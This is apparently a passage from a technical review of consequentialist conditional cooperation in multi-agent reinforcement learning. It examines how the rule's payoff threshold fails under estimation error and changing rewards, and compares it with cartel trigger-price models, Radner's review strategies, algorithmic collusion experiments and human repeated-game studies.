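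In Risky Pong, each time the agent loses a point, it could subtract the average penalty of 2 from its total instead of the actual penalty of 0 or 20. That would turn the game back into the plain version, where CCC reacts after a single point. The agent would have to recognise a lost point and know its average penalty, but it would not have to evaluate every movement of the partner's paddle.

A more general approach is to learn from rewards which actions do harm, and watch for them. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, trained a network to predict which action by another agent would most reduce an agent's reward. The network gives each possible action a probability, and the agent counts an action as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. The agent then fines the defector, giving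 up some of its own reward to do so, and imposes larger fines for more harmful actions. It imposes fines less often if past fines have not reduced defection.

Tang and colleagues tested this method on a 5 × 5 version of Coins in which a full fine reduced each side's reward by 1.1, slightly more than a stolen coin was worth. Agents that trained together learned to leave each other's coins alone and earned a combined 24.6. Without the network that identifies defection, they earned only 0.01. Fining less often when fines failed had hardly any effect on the total, so the benefit in this game came mainly from identifying the right actions to punish.

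The network learns over many games before the agents learn how to play, so rare, large losses could average out during training and need not delay detection later. But it learns only from the reward at the same step as the action. This is enough in Coins, where the owner of a stolen coin loses 2 immediately. In Pong, the shot comes many frames before the lost point, so the network would also have to learn from later rewards. Much like amTFT, it would then need accurate estimates of what an action will lead to.

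## What happens when the payoff estimate is wrong or goes out of date

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained their policies, froze them, and computed the threshold by simulating the same game that the agents then played. They therefore never tested what happens if the game changes after training. Risky Pong came closest, but they changed only the size and frequency of the losses and kept the average loss the same.

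The CCC figures below are therefore calculations from the rule, mostly using the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs (3, 0, 5 and 1). The experimental results come from related agents and apply only partly to CCC.

### How large an error the rule tolerates

Suppose the estimate of the payoff from mutual cooperation, ρ(C, C), is too high by e, and the estimate of the payoff from being exploited, ρ(C, D), is correct. With a partner who always cooperates, a cooperating agent averages ρ(C, C) in the long run. This is below its threshold if

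(1 − α) × (ρ(C, C) + e) + α × ρ(C, D) > ρ(C, C)

or, after rearranging, if

e > α × (ρ(C, C) − ρ(C, D)) / (1 − α)

With a slack (α) of 0.05, the limit is 0.05 × 3 / 0.95, or 0.158, so an overestimate of little more than 5% makes the agent abandon steady cooperation with a perfect cooperator. An error in the exploited payoff matters much less because that payoff has a weight of only 0.05 in the threshold. Its estimate would have to be too high by 3 to have the same effect.

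The result depends on the partner. Suppose the agent's estimate is 3.25, which gives a threshold of 3.0875. If the partner always cooperates, the agent occasionally defects, gets a payoff of 5, and returns to cooperating once its average has recovered. In the long run it defects in about 4% of rounds, which lowers the partner's average payoff from 3 to 2.87.

If the partner is another CCC agent, cooperation collapses almost at once, even if the partner's estimate is correct. Both cooperate in round one. The first agent defects in round two because its 3 points are below its threshold of 3.0875, and its partner defects in round three in response. Both then have 8 points, but the first needs more than 9.26 to cooperate and the second more than 8.55, so both defect forever.

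An estimate that is too low causes no such conflict, but it lets the partner exploit the agent more. With an estimate of 2.7, the threshold is 2.565. The partner can then defect in 14.5% of rounds and average 3.29, compared with 3.10 if the estimate were correct. The agent's total stays above the threshold, so the agent can't tell from its records that anything is wrong.

More slack makes the agent less sensitive to overestimates, but it also raises what a partner can gain when the estimate is right:

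| Slack (α) | Largest overestimate the agent tolerates | As a share of the true payoff | Most a partner can average if the estimate is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.158 | 5% | 3.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 11% | 3.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 25% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 100% | 4.00 |

### Why short games hide the error

The low percentile in the practical version of the rule covers an overestimate for a while, but not permanently.

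Suppose rewards are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. After t steps, the 10th percentile of the totals is about 1.28 × √t below their average. With an overestimate of 0.25 and a slack of 0.05, the threshold is

0.95 × (3.25t − 1.28√t) ≈ 3.0875t − 1.22√t

A cooperating agent with a cooperating partner expects a total of 3t. The error therefore costs it 0.0875 at every step, while the protection from the percentile grows only with the square root of t. The two are equal near step 193, and from then on the expected total is below the threshold. The same calculation for other errors gives:

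| Overestimate | Step at which the expected total falls below the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | Never |
| 0.16 | About 370,000 |
| 0.20 | About 926 |
| 0.25 | About 193 |
| 0.50 | About 14 |

False alarms start well before that point because many games go worse than expected. If the totals are roughly normally distributed, an overestimate of 0.25 puts 37% of honest games below the threshold at step 100, compared with 0.3% when the estimate is correct.

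Quite large errors in the estimate would go unnoticed in a Fishery game of 1,000 steps. Two cooperators earned 141 each, and if fish arrive independently, the 10th percentile is about 26 lower. The average cooperating agent would finish a game below its threshold only if the estimate were more than about 32, or 23%, too high. In an endless game, where only the slack matters, the limit is about 4%. If the estimate were 10% too high, the average agent would still be above its threshold after 1,000 steps but would fall below it after roughly 10,000.

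### When the game becomes poorer or richer

Even an estimate that was correct at first can go out of date. Suppose two CCC agents have cooperated for N rounds, each getting 3 per round, when all payoffs fall by 10%, so that mutual cooperation now brings each of them 2.7. Neither agent has defected, and the threshold is still 2.85.

Each agent has a surplus of 0.15 × N from the good years and now loses 0.15 per round. After another N rounds the surplus is gone, and both agents treat the scarcity as betrayal and defect. A larger fall in the payoff ends cooperation sooner. If cooperation brought only 2.4, for example, the surplus would last N/3 rounds. A fall to anything above 2.85 would not reduce the surplus.

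The delay between the change in payoffs and the agents' defection makes the cause hard to find. If the payoffs fell after round 10,000, the agents would start to defect after round 20,000, and a developer who looked for a change shortly before the defection began would find none.

A temporary shortage can also end cooperation permanently if it outlasts the surplus. Even if both agents cooperated again, earning 2.7 a round could not raise their averages above 2.85. If the payoffs later returned to their old level, the agents still would not resume cooperating, because each would be waiting for its average to recover first.

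If the payoffs rise by 10% instead, mutual cooperation brings 3.3 and the agents have no reason to defect. But a partner can now defect in about 14% of rounds and average 3.6 without bringing the agent's average below its threshold.

### Comparing the two players' rewards

A fall in the payoffs to 2.7 lowers a cooperating agent's average as much as a partner who defects in a tenth of the rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma the agent could tell the two apart from its individual payoffs, but in Fishery both would mean a somewhat smaller catch. An agent that knows only its own average has to respond to both the same way, although it should keep cooperating in the first case and punish its partner in the second.

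Research on win-stay, lose-shift rules points to the same limitation. These rules count a payoff as good if it reaches an "aspiration level". *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels* (Posch, Pichler and Sigmund, 1998) analysed what happens when this level adapts in two-player, two-move games, and concluded that rules based only on a player's own payoff are not enough in many social interactions. In *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitatation*, Posch studied a large population in which players meet at random. The population reached the highest symmetric payoff if each player used the current opponent's last payoff as the aspiration level.

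Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest comparing both players' rewards in games that are permanently rich or poor. This comparison could also help when payoffs change during play. Suppose a partner defects in a tenth of the rounds, so that the partner averages 3.2 and the agent 2.7, a ratio of 1.19. If all payoffs fall by 10%, so do both averages, and the ratio stays the same. Two cooperators have a ratio of 1 before and after the fall, so an agent that used the ratio would keep cooperating with a cooperating partner.

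The ratio of the two players' rewards is reliable when a shock multiplies both by the same factor, but if the shock subtracts a fixed amount from both, only the difference is reliable. Neither is reliable if the shock affects only one player. If fish became scarcer on the agent's shore alone, so that the agent earned 2.7 and its neighbour 3, the ratio would be 1.11, the same as if the neighbour had defected in about 6% of rounds.

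A Fishery agent could make either comparison only if its neighbour reported its catch, and a neighbour who overfished would have a reason to lie.

### Experiments with changing rewards

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that exchange such reports. It studies peer incentives, with which agents reward or penalise one another while they learn. Many of these methods use incentives of a fixed size, which work only if the size suits the game's payoffs. In one of them, MATE, agents pass each other tokens of fixed value. For the payoffs used here, the token value must be at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. Multiplying all payoffs by 10 would raise that minimum to 10 but leave the dilemma unchanged.

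The paper's own method, DRIVE, replaces the fixed amount with a difference between rewards. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference, which both agents use to adjust the rewards they learn from. If one player repeatedly earns 5 by exploiting another who earns 0, the exchange swaps their payoffs, so cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does.

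Altmann and colleagues trained agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four players, and in Harvest, where 12 players share apples that grow back more slowly when few are left. They changed the rewards during training in four ways:

| Change over 4,000 rounds of training | Effect on DRIVE |
|---|---|
| Steady rise to five times the original | None of significance |
| Decay to under 2% of the original | None of significance |
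| Ten times the original, then further rises in steps | None of significance |
| Shrinking swings that repeatedly approach zero | Brief drops in cooperation, then recovery |

MATE matched or nearly matched DRIVE when rewards were constant. When rewards changed, its agents cooperated much less in every case except Harvest with steadily rising rewards, and they sometimes did worse than agents without incentives. LIO, in which agents learn how large their incentives should be, did as well as before in four-player Coins but worse in the other games.

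A third method, inequity aversion, also compares players' rewards, but it weights the differences with fixed coefficients. When rewards changed, it never did better than agents without incentives in either version of Coins. Comparing rewards is therefore not enough if the rule also contains a constant that suits only one reward scale.

CCC's threshold is such a number because it is a fixed amount of reward. If every reward in the game doubles or halves, the best actions stay the same, so the cooperative and defecting policies are still right and only the threshold is wrong. A developer who knew the new scale could correct the threshold by multiplying it by the same factor. The agent cannot work out this factor from its own rewards, for the reason given above.

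DRIVE solves the problem only for partners who take part honestly. If an exploited player doesn't reply, the defector keeps its payoff of 5, and a false reply can cancel a deserved penalty or impose an undeserved one. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their proof covers only changes that affect all players' rewards in the same way.

### Partners who cooperate in unfamiliar ways

The estimate can also be wrong for a particular partner even when the game has not changed. Lerer and Peysakhovich showed that a rule that requires every partner to cooperate in exactly the way it learned can fail badly. They tested Grim, an agent that defects forever once its partner takes any action other than the one Grim's own cooperative policy recommends. In Coins, two Grim agents earned 2 each, the same as two defectors. Two pure cooperators earned 68 each, and two amTFT agents, which judge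 actions by their expected results, earned 63.

CCC should share amTFT's tolerance here, because a partner who takes a different route to the same result leaves the agent's reward unchanged. It is less tolerant of partners whose cooperation brings slightly worse results. Suppose two separately trained agents get in each other's way and earn 2.8 each per round instead of 3. This is below the threshold of 2.85, so in a long game both end up defecting and earning 1 each, which means a shortfall of 0.2 leads to a further loss of 1.8 per round. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* points out that where full cooperation is hard to achieve, a lower degree of it can still be much better than none.

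The simulations may make this mistake more likely, since two policies that trained together may have adapted to each other. A developer with many trained pairs, as in Fishery, could instead simulate games between cooperators from different pairs. If policies that didn't train together cooperate less well, this would give a lower and more realistic estimate.

### Retraining the estimate during play

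An agent can respond to drift by continually updating its estimate of the cooperative payoff. For example, it could divide the game into blocks of 1,000 rounds. At the start of each new block, it would set the estimate to its average reward from the previous block and reset its total to zero.

This would repair the damage from a fall in payoffs. If the payoff for mutual cooperation drops from 3 to 2.7 at the start of a block, two such agents defect for nearly all of that block and average about 0.9. Their next threshold is therefore below 0.9, so they cooperate in the first round of the following block, earn 2.7, and continue to cooperate. They lose one block of cooperation, whereas two agents with a frozen estimate would eventually stop cooperating entirely.

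But an agent that learns from its recent rewards can also come to accept exploitation as normal. Suppose its partner defects in 4% of rounds in the first block and then reduces the agent's average by a further 4% in each new block. Each reduction is within the 5% slack, so if the partner spaces its defections evenly, the agent never retaliates. After 10 blocks the agent averages 1.99. After 27 it averages just under 1, less than it would get from mutual defection, and it still cooperates in every round. By then its partner averages 4.34.

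A partner who always defects would also benefit. In the first block, the agent defects in return and averages about 1. It then takes 1 as the payoff of cooperation and sets its threshold at 0.95. Mutual defection meets this threshold, so the agent sometimes cooperates with the defector. The agent's average and threshold fall by about 5% in each later block. After about 14 updates, the partner earns more by always defecting than by always cooperating.

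A developer could limit the loss by setting a minimum for the threshold. Data that the partner can't influence would be a better basis for the update. For Fishery, the developer might correct the simulator using an independent count of how many young fish appear, then repeat the simulations.

### How fast a reference level should adapt

Studies of aspiration levels offer some evidence on the speed of updating. In Masuda and Nakamura (2010), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, players become more likely to repeat a move if its payoff exceeds the level A and more likely to change it otherwise. After each round, the level moves toward the latest payoff r:

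new A = (1 − h) × A + h × r

With h at 0 the level never changes, and with h at 1 it equals the last payoff. In simulations with the payoffs used here, two such players mostly cooperated if they reacted strongly to each payoff and h was low or intermediate. Higher values of h reduced cooperation. When h was below about 0.03, updating was so slow that the level could not settle within 1,000 rounds, so the outcome depended on where it had started.

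Masuda and Nakamura also matched the player, with h at 0.3, against partners who followed fixed rules. In every case, the average aspiration level was indistinguishable from the average payoff, which was about 1 against a constant defector and above 4.5 against a constant cooperator. The level therefore adapted to what the partner provided, as in the calculation for CCC. The defector did not profit, because the player found 1 satisfactory and repeated the defection that had produced it. A CCC agent that finds 1 satisfactory instead switches to cooperation.

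Tanabe and Masuda (2011), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, found that low expectations can also keep two players from cooperating. They used payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defected. Two players who began by defecting with aspiration levels below 2 were satisfied with mutual defection, and their levels settled at 2. An accidental cooperative move could raise both levels above 2, so that mutual defection no longer satisfied them, but with these payoffs that happened only if h was below about 0.18.

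Slow adaptation can also help in bargaining. Napel (2002) simulated a simple repeated ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Players who were slow to change their aspirations tended to get better results.

These findings favour a retrained estimate that changes slowly, but they can't be used to set CCC's update rate, because dissatisfied players in these models change their move, while a dissatisfied CCC agent always defects. Slow updating also doesn't prevent the gradual exploitation described above, because a partner who knows the rate can exploit the agent over a longer period.

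### Errors in learned value models

Simulated games give actual reward totals, so an agent that uses them to estimate payoffs doesn't need a network to predict future reward. The accuracy of the estimates still depends on the policies and the simulator. In a very long game of Fishery, a simulator that produced 5% too many fish would be enough to cause false alarms.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tried using a trained Q function instead of simulations in amTFT. This was difficult because bias accumulates over a game and because the network has to be accurate for actions that cooperators never take, which are the ones the agent has to judge. In Coins, two cooperators never pick up each other's coins, so a network trained only on their games gets no examples of theft.

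They therefore added a second stage of training for Coins. The partner followed the finished cooperative policy, while the learner mixed cooperative, selfish and random behaviour to produce the missing examples. The resulting network could maintain cooperation but was still less efficient than rollouts.

Morri and colleagues go further and let an agent learn its values while it plays. Their method, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, uses a CUSUM test to decide when to defect:

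1. Calculate the value the agent would expect if its partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy.
2. Subtract the value of the action the partner actually took.
3. Add the shortfall to a running score, which never drops below zero.
4. If the score passes a limit, defect for a fixed number of steps, reset the score to zero, and return to cooperation.

Suppose only the current round counts, and the cooperative policy cooperates 90% of the time. A cooperating agent then expects a payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 and the score rises by 2.7. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 and the score falls by 0.3. With a limit of 5, two defections in a row would trigger punishment.

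This test should withstand some errors that would mislead CCC. Both values come from the same network at the same moment, so an error that raises or lowers them equally cancels out. But errors in the difference between them can add up. If the network undervalues a harmless habit of the partner's by 0.05 per step, the score reaches 5 after 100 such steps. The agent returns to cooperation after a fixed time, so a false alarm need not be permanent. The test requires the agent to see the full state and its partner's actions, which is not possible in Fishery.

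Morri and colleagues matched the agent with a partner that learned selfishly by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In one version, they trained the agent's policies and values beforehand and froze them. In the other, the agent kept learning during the games. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they used a stag hunt, in which hunting together pays best but hunting alone brings a loss, and the traveler's dilemma. In the latter, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both get that number if they agree. Otherwise, the lower bidder gets the lower number plus 2 and the other gets it minus 2, so each is tempted to undercut slightly. The players' combined rewards at the end of training were:

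| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | Frozen agent with PPO | Learning agent with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 ± 0.02 | 5.99 ± 0.02 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 ± 0.01 | 7.98 ± 0.04 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 20 | 14 ± 4 | 19.3 ± 1.7 | 16.8 ± 2.9 |

In the two simpler games, the agent that learned the values during play did practically as well as the one with frozen values. In the traveler's dilemma, which has nine moves instead of two, the learning agent did worse on average, though their ranges overlap. The partner's behaviour changed throughout these experiments, but the payoffs did not, so even the frozen values never went out of date.

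The case for switching was weaker in CleanUp-Lite, a game on a small grid where apples grow faster if someone cleans a river. Cleaning earns nothing, and either player can "zap" the other, which stops it from acting for five rounds. Morri and colleagues tested only learning agents here. Two PPO learners together earned 14 ± 5, a PPO learner and an agent that could switch to defection earned 16 ± 2, and a PPO learner and an agent that always cooperated earned 18 ± 5. The switching agent attempted about twice as many zaps as the always-cooperating agent. Its PPO partner cleaned somewhat more, but a player can't clean while zapped. Morri and colleagues conclude that punishment has limited value when the main difficulty is coordination.

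## Evidence from cartels and from people in laboratory games

More than thirty years before CCC, economists were studying cooperation between players who can't see each other's actions. Their main example was the cartel, in which firms agree to produce less so they can all charge more. Each firm gains by secretly producing more than its share. The others see only that the price has dropped, which could just as well mean that demand was weak. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite this work but note that it mostly proves that cooperative equilibria exist in simple repeated games, whereas they wanted a strategy that does well in complex ones.

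### Trigger prices

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed a cartel whose members observe only the market price. The price depends on the firms' total output and on random changes in demand that no firm can see. Every firm follows the same rule:

1. Produce the agreed, restricted output.
2. If the price falls below a fixed "trigger price", switch to the competitive output for a set number of periods, whatever the price does in the meantime.
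3. Go back to the restricted output.

The competitive output here is the Cournot output, the amount that is best for each firm given what the others produce. Step 2 is a price war, which plays the same role as CCC's defecting policy.

The threat works if the extra risk of a war outweighs the gain from cheating. Suppose a firm earns 3 a week while the cartel holds, 5 in a week when it cheats, and 1 a week during a war, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In an example of Green and Porter's, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of honest weeks and a war lasts ten weeks. Wars then start after 40 weeks of cooperation on average, and an honest firm earns

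(40 × 3 + 10 × 1) / 50 = 2.6

a week. Ignoring discounting, a war costs the firm 10 × (2.6 − 1) = 16. Cheating for a week gains it 2, which is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a war by less than 2/16, or 12.5 percentage points. The cartel is therefore safe if one firm's cheating would push the weekly chance of a war above 15%.

In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this. When the price falls below the trigger, the firms know that demand was weak, but they start a price war anyway. If they let low prices pass whenever they trusted one another, each firm could overproduce without risking a price war, and the trust would no longer be justified. A CCC developer faces the same trade-off when choosing the percentile and the slack.

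A cartel can also reduce its members' temptation to cheat by producing more than the output that would maximise joint profit. *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter, 1981) showed that the best cartel generally does this, giving up some profit in normal times so that price wars can be shorter or rarer. Noisier demand never lowers the best output and may raise it. CCC lacks this option because its cooperative policy always aims for the highest joint reward, however noisy the game is.

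The price is also public, so all the firms start and end a price war together. Green and Porter include this common signal among their model's conditions. Two CCC agents track separate private totals, so one may defect while the other still cooperates, and in the prisoner's dilemma they can get stuck in mutual defection. A price war ends after a set period, even if the firms haven't made up their losses.

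However, the firms look only at the latest price. A firm therefore can't offset cheating with years of earlier good behaviour, as CCC's partner can, but the firms also ignore the evidence that builds up when prices stay slightly low for a long time.

### Reviewing performance against a quota

The economist Roy Radner worked on rules that do add up results over time. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, considered a principal who pays an agent to do a job but sees only whether each attempt succeeds, not how hard the agent tried. The principal uses a "review strategy":

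1. Pay the agreed wage for R periods.
2. Count the successes. The agent passes if there are at least aR − B, where a is the success rate expected from the agreed effort and B is a margin for bad luck.
3. If the agent passes, start a new review. If not, offer only the terms of a one-off deal for M periods, and then start a new review.

In the general version of the model, the principal adds up their own utility instead of counting successes. The test then compares the principal's accumulated payoff with the payoff expected from cooperation, less a margin, which is almost the same as CCC's test. Only the principal needs such a test, because the agent can see what the principal pays.

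Radner makes the margin B grow faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R itself. The table shows the effect for a success rate of 0.8 and an illustrative margin of 0.5 × R^0.75. The last column uses Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a random total can be far from its average.

| Length of review (R) | Expected successes | Margin (B) | Margin as a share of R | Chance that an honest agent fails |
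|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 15.8 | 15.8% | At most 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 500 | 5% | At most 0.64% |
| 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 15,811 | 1.6% | At most 0.064% |

As reviews get longer, honest agents fail less often, and a lazy agent can safely skip a smaller share of successes. With CCC's margins, longer games bring neither improvement. The same share of honest totals falls below the percentile at a given step, and the slack (α) lets a partner cheat in the same share of rounds.

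CCC could adopt a margin like Radner's, but only with a very accurate estimate of the cooperative payoff. In Radner's model, the principal knows the true success rate. If the principal had to estimate it, and put a true rate of 0.8 at 0.85, the quota for a review of 10,000 periods would be 8,000. An honest agent averages 8,000 successes, and so would fail about half the time. In a review of a million periods, the quota would be about 834,000, and an honest agent would almost always fail. CCC's proportional slack is wasteful if the payoff is known exactly, but it tolerates the same percentage error in a game of any length.

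Radner proved that if both players are patient enough, review strategies form an equilibrium that comes as close as desired to fully efficient cooperation. (For games that end, Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, had shown the weaker result that a long enough game has an efficient arrangement from which no player can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating.) Two CCC agents, by contrast, are not in equilibrium.

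Under a review strategy, an agent who has already met the quota has no reason to work until the next review, and neither does one who is too far behind to catch up. Radner suggests letting the agent share in any successes above the quota and lengthening the penalty for larger shortfalls. CCC in effect does the second, since its retaliation lasts until the shortfall is gone. It also checks its total at every step instead of at review dates, but a partner with a surplus from earlier cooperation can still cooperate less until the surplus is used up.

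The three rules compare as follows:

| | Green and Porter's cartel | Radner's principal | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Latest market price | Total since the last review | Own total since the start |
| Time of check | Every period outside a war | End of each review | Every step |
| Length of retaliation | Fixed | Fixed | Until the total recovers |
| Source of the expected level | Known demand and costs | Known success rate or utility | Trained policies and simulations |

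The rule most similar in form to CCC may be one studied by Cho (1995) in *On the complexity of repeated principal agent games*. The rule condenses the whole history of a principal-agent game into a weighted sum of past results and chooses an action by comparing that sum with a single threshold. Cho found that such rules can sustain nearly every outcome that more complicated strategies can, at least when players care only about long-run averages.

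That condition matters when both sides can shirk. In a partnership, each partner sees only the joint result. Radner (1986), in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, proved that partners who care only about long-run averages can sustain efficient cooperation. But Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, constructed a partnership in which every equilibrium falls short of full efficiency by at least a fixed amount, however slightly the partners discount the future. The CCC theorem is also about long-run averages, so it may have little bearing on players who are even slightly impatient.

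Another difference is that the partner can't see a CCC agent's total, which makes it harder to cheat just within the limit. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, studied how much a principal can gain from keeping such information private. They found that privacy makes more outcomes possible, but the gain is small under fairly general conditions. As the players become more patient, the remaining inefficiency shrinks at about the same rate with private signals as with public ones.

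### The railway cartel of the 1880s

Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their model well. The railways had formed a cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, and grain from Chicago was an important part of their traffic. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) tested the theory on weekly data from 1880 to 1886.

Porter inferred from prices and quantities whether the cartel was cooperating or in a price war. The model had one equation for demand and another for how the railways set prices, and it allowed pricing to switch between a cooperative and a competitive pattern. Porter chose the estimates that made the observed data most likely. Porter's test rejected the alternative explanation that the railways never changed their behaviour and that prices moved only because demand and costs did.

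According to Green and Porter, the estimates are close to those in their example, with about one price war a year lasting about ten weeks, which would mean the railways cooperated in roughly 80% of weeks. In their model, price wars keep the cartel going. Economists had usually taken sharp falls in price as a sign that a cartel was breaking down or trying to drive out a new competitor. Some had concluded that governments need not intervene in such markets, because competition was already undermining the cartels.

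The switching pattern doesn't show what set off the price wars. Ellison's *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994) re-examined the cartel and compared Green and Porter's theory with one by Rotemberg and Saloner, in which the temptation to cheat is greatest when demand is high. The estimates gave "some support" to Green and Porter's predictions. Ellison also investigated whether the railways secretly cut their prices. If they did, some of the wars may have punished real cheating, whereas no firm cheats in Green and Porter's equilibrium.

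Other researchers have pointed to shipping on the Great Lakes, which competed for the railways' traffic when the lakes were open. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, modelled a cartel whose members expect this competition. They showed that the cartel can't sustain the highest joint profit even before the lakes open, since the prospect of lower profits later weakens the threat of punishment. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, used weekly grain prices in Chicago and New York to work out what transport rates traders expected, and added these expectations to Porter's model.

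The opening of the lakes is a historical example of the kind of change that makes a game difficult for CCC. A railway that judged its rivals by a year-round average would see poor results whenever the lakes opened, even if nobody had cheated. CCC's threshold has a separate value for each step, so it can follow a regular season if the simulator includes it, but it could not allow for a year in which shipping was unusually cheap.

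Evidence from another industry suggests that the theory identifies at least some of the right factors. Levenstein's *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* uses the bromine cartel's records from 1885 to 1914, which can show why firms acted as they did in a way that weekly prices can't. The firms' patience, information, expectations, and ability to design rewards and punishments all helped determine whether they could collude.

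### Pricing algorithms that see only the market price

Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, put learning algorithms into a version of Green and Porter's market. In each period, two firms choose an output between 70 and 105, in steps of 2.5. Production is free, and the price is the firms' total output subtracted from either 290 or 310, which are equally likely. A firm that sees a low price often can't tell whether its rival produced more or demand was low.

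Each firm used Q-learning, a simple method that stores an estimated long-run payoff for every combination of situation and action. The situation consisted only of the previous period's price. The algorithms sometimes tried outputs at random, but did so less often over time. They had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate. Calzolari and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

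With competitive behaviour, each firm would produce 100 and earn 10,000 per period on average. With full collusion, each would produce 75 and earn 11,250. The table gives the algorithms' profits as a percentage of the way from the first figure to the second:

| | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Firms see each other's past output | 84.16% | 79.72% |
| Firms see only the past price | 89.60% | 76.25% |

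Random demand lowered the score by 4.44 points when the firms saw each other's output and by 13.35 points when they saw only the price. Calzolari and colleagues attribute the difference, 8.91 points, to imperfect monitoring. When they made demand vary between 250 and 350, the difference was nearly 18 points, but the firms still got 72% of the way to full collusion.

The algorithms maintained these profits by punishing low prices. When Calzolari and colleagues forced one firm to raise its output for a single period, the other firm raised its own output, and both then gradually returned to the earlier level. A chance fall in demand set off the same reaction. An algorithm that stores only one price can't track how long a price war has lasted, so it can't follow Green and Porter's rule exactly. Instead, it raised output less as the price recovered, and the war gradually ended.

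These algorithms learned to judge by outcomes, whereas Peysakhovich and Lerer wrote that part of CCC by hand. But the algorithms never estimated what full collusion would pay and had no explicit threshold. They learned which output worked best after each price against their particular rival. When Calzolari and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the score fell from about 75% to about 40%. It passed 60% again within a few thousand periods because the algorithms kept learning. A CCC agent with frozen policies cannot adjust to a new partner this way.

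The same experiment shows that cooperation between players can harm everyone else. If both firms produce the same steady amount, a score of 76.25% corresponds to an output of about 87 each and a price of about 126, compared with 100 under competition. Buyers lose about 4,800 per period, counting the higher price and the purchases they no longer make, while the two firms together gain about 1,900. A CCC agent in this market would learn a cooperative policy that maximises the firms' joint profit, because buyers are not players in the game. It would treat a rival that charged customers less as a defector.

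### People judging throws of the dice

Cartel data can't show whether people care about outcomes for their own sake, because the firms had only outcomes to judge by. To find out, researchers have to let people see both a partner's choice and the outcome.

In 2009, Cushman, Dreber, Wang and Costa ran an experiment with the dice game that Peysakhovich and Lerer use to contrast CCC with amTFT, its action-based counterpart. One player divided $10 with another by choosing one of three dice to roll. The first die usually gave a selfish split, the second a fair one and the third a generous one, so the result did not always match the choice. The second player could then reward or punish the first.

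People responded strongly to how the die landed. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2009) that he tends to reward someone who picks the stingy die if the money comes to him, and might punish someone who picks the generous die if it doesn't. A pure CCC agent would do the same. People also considered which die was chosen, but Peysakhovich and Lerer note that people often rely on consequences much more heavily than is optimal. They suggest that people use habits of judgement that work reasonably well across many situations, instead of working out the best response to each.

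The dice game can separate outcomes from intentions, but its players do not meet again, so it can't show whether judging by outcomes keeps cooperation going. It also doesn't let players leave a bad partner, which is another common response. Martin and Cushman (2015) distinguish leaving a partner from punishing them to change their behaviour, and used a similar game to test whether the two responses depend on intentions and outcomes in the same way. CCC can only punish. This doesn't limit it in Fishery, where the agent can't change neighbours, but a firm can often find another supplier.

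### Repeated games with mistakes

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the game sometimes changed a player's intended move. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. A CCC agent would have nearly the same information in this game, since its own payoff reveals the partner's actual move.

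People cooperated substantially more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium than when they did not. In the games with a cooperative equilibrium, cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were "lenient", meaning they did not retaliate after a first defection, and many were also quick to return to cooperation after retaliating. Strategies varied widely, which Fudenberg and colleagues take as a sign that players had not fully learned how others played. Camerer and colleagues repeated the study, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, in 2016. Theirs is the only repetition listed in FORRT's atlas of replications, which records it as successful.

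CCC is much less lenient than this at the start of a game. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent overlooks a first defection in round n only if its slack is above 1/n, so an agent with a slack of 0.05 retaliates against a first defection in any of the first 20 rounds. To overlook one in round four, it would need a slack above 0.25, and a partner who knew this could average more than 3.50 by cheating regularly. A person can be lenient and lose less by counting defections, for example by retaliating only after two in a row.

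The same three researchers later let players see the intended move as well as the actual one. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without mistakes, and most players responded only to what their partner had meant to do. This seems to conflict with the dice experiment, but a player who will meet the same partner again needs to predict what the partner will do next, and the intended move is better evidence of that than an accident. The experiment suggests that people who judge by outcomes in repeated games do so largely because they can't see intentions. CCC uses outcomes in Fishery for the same reason.

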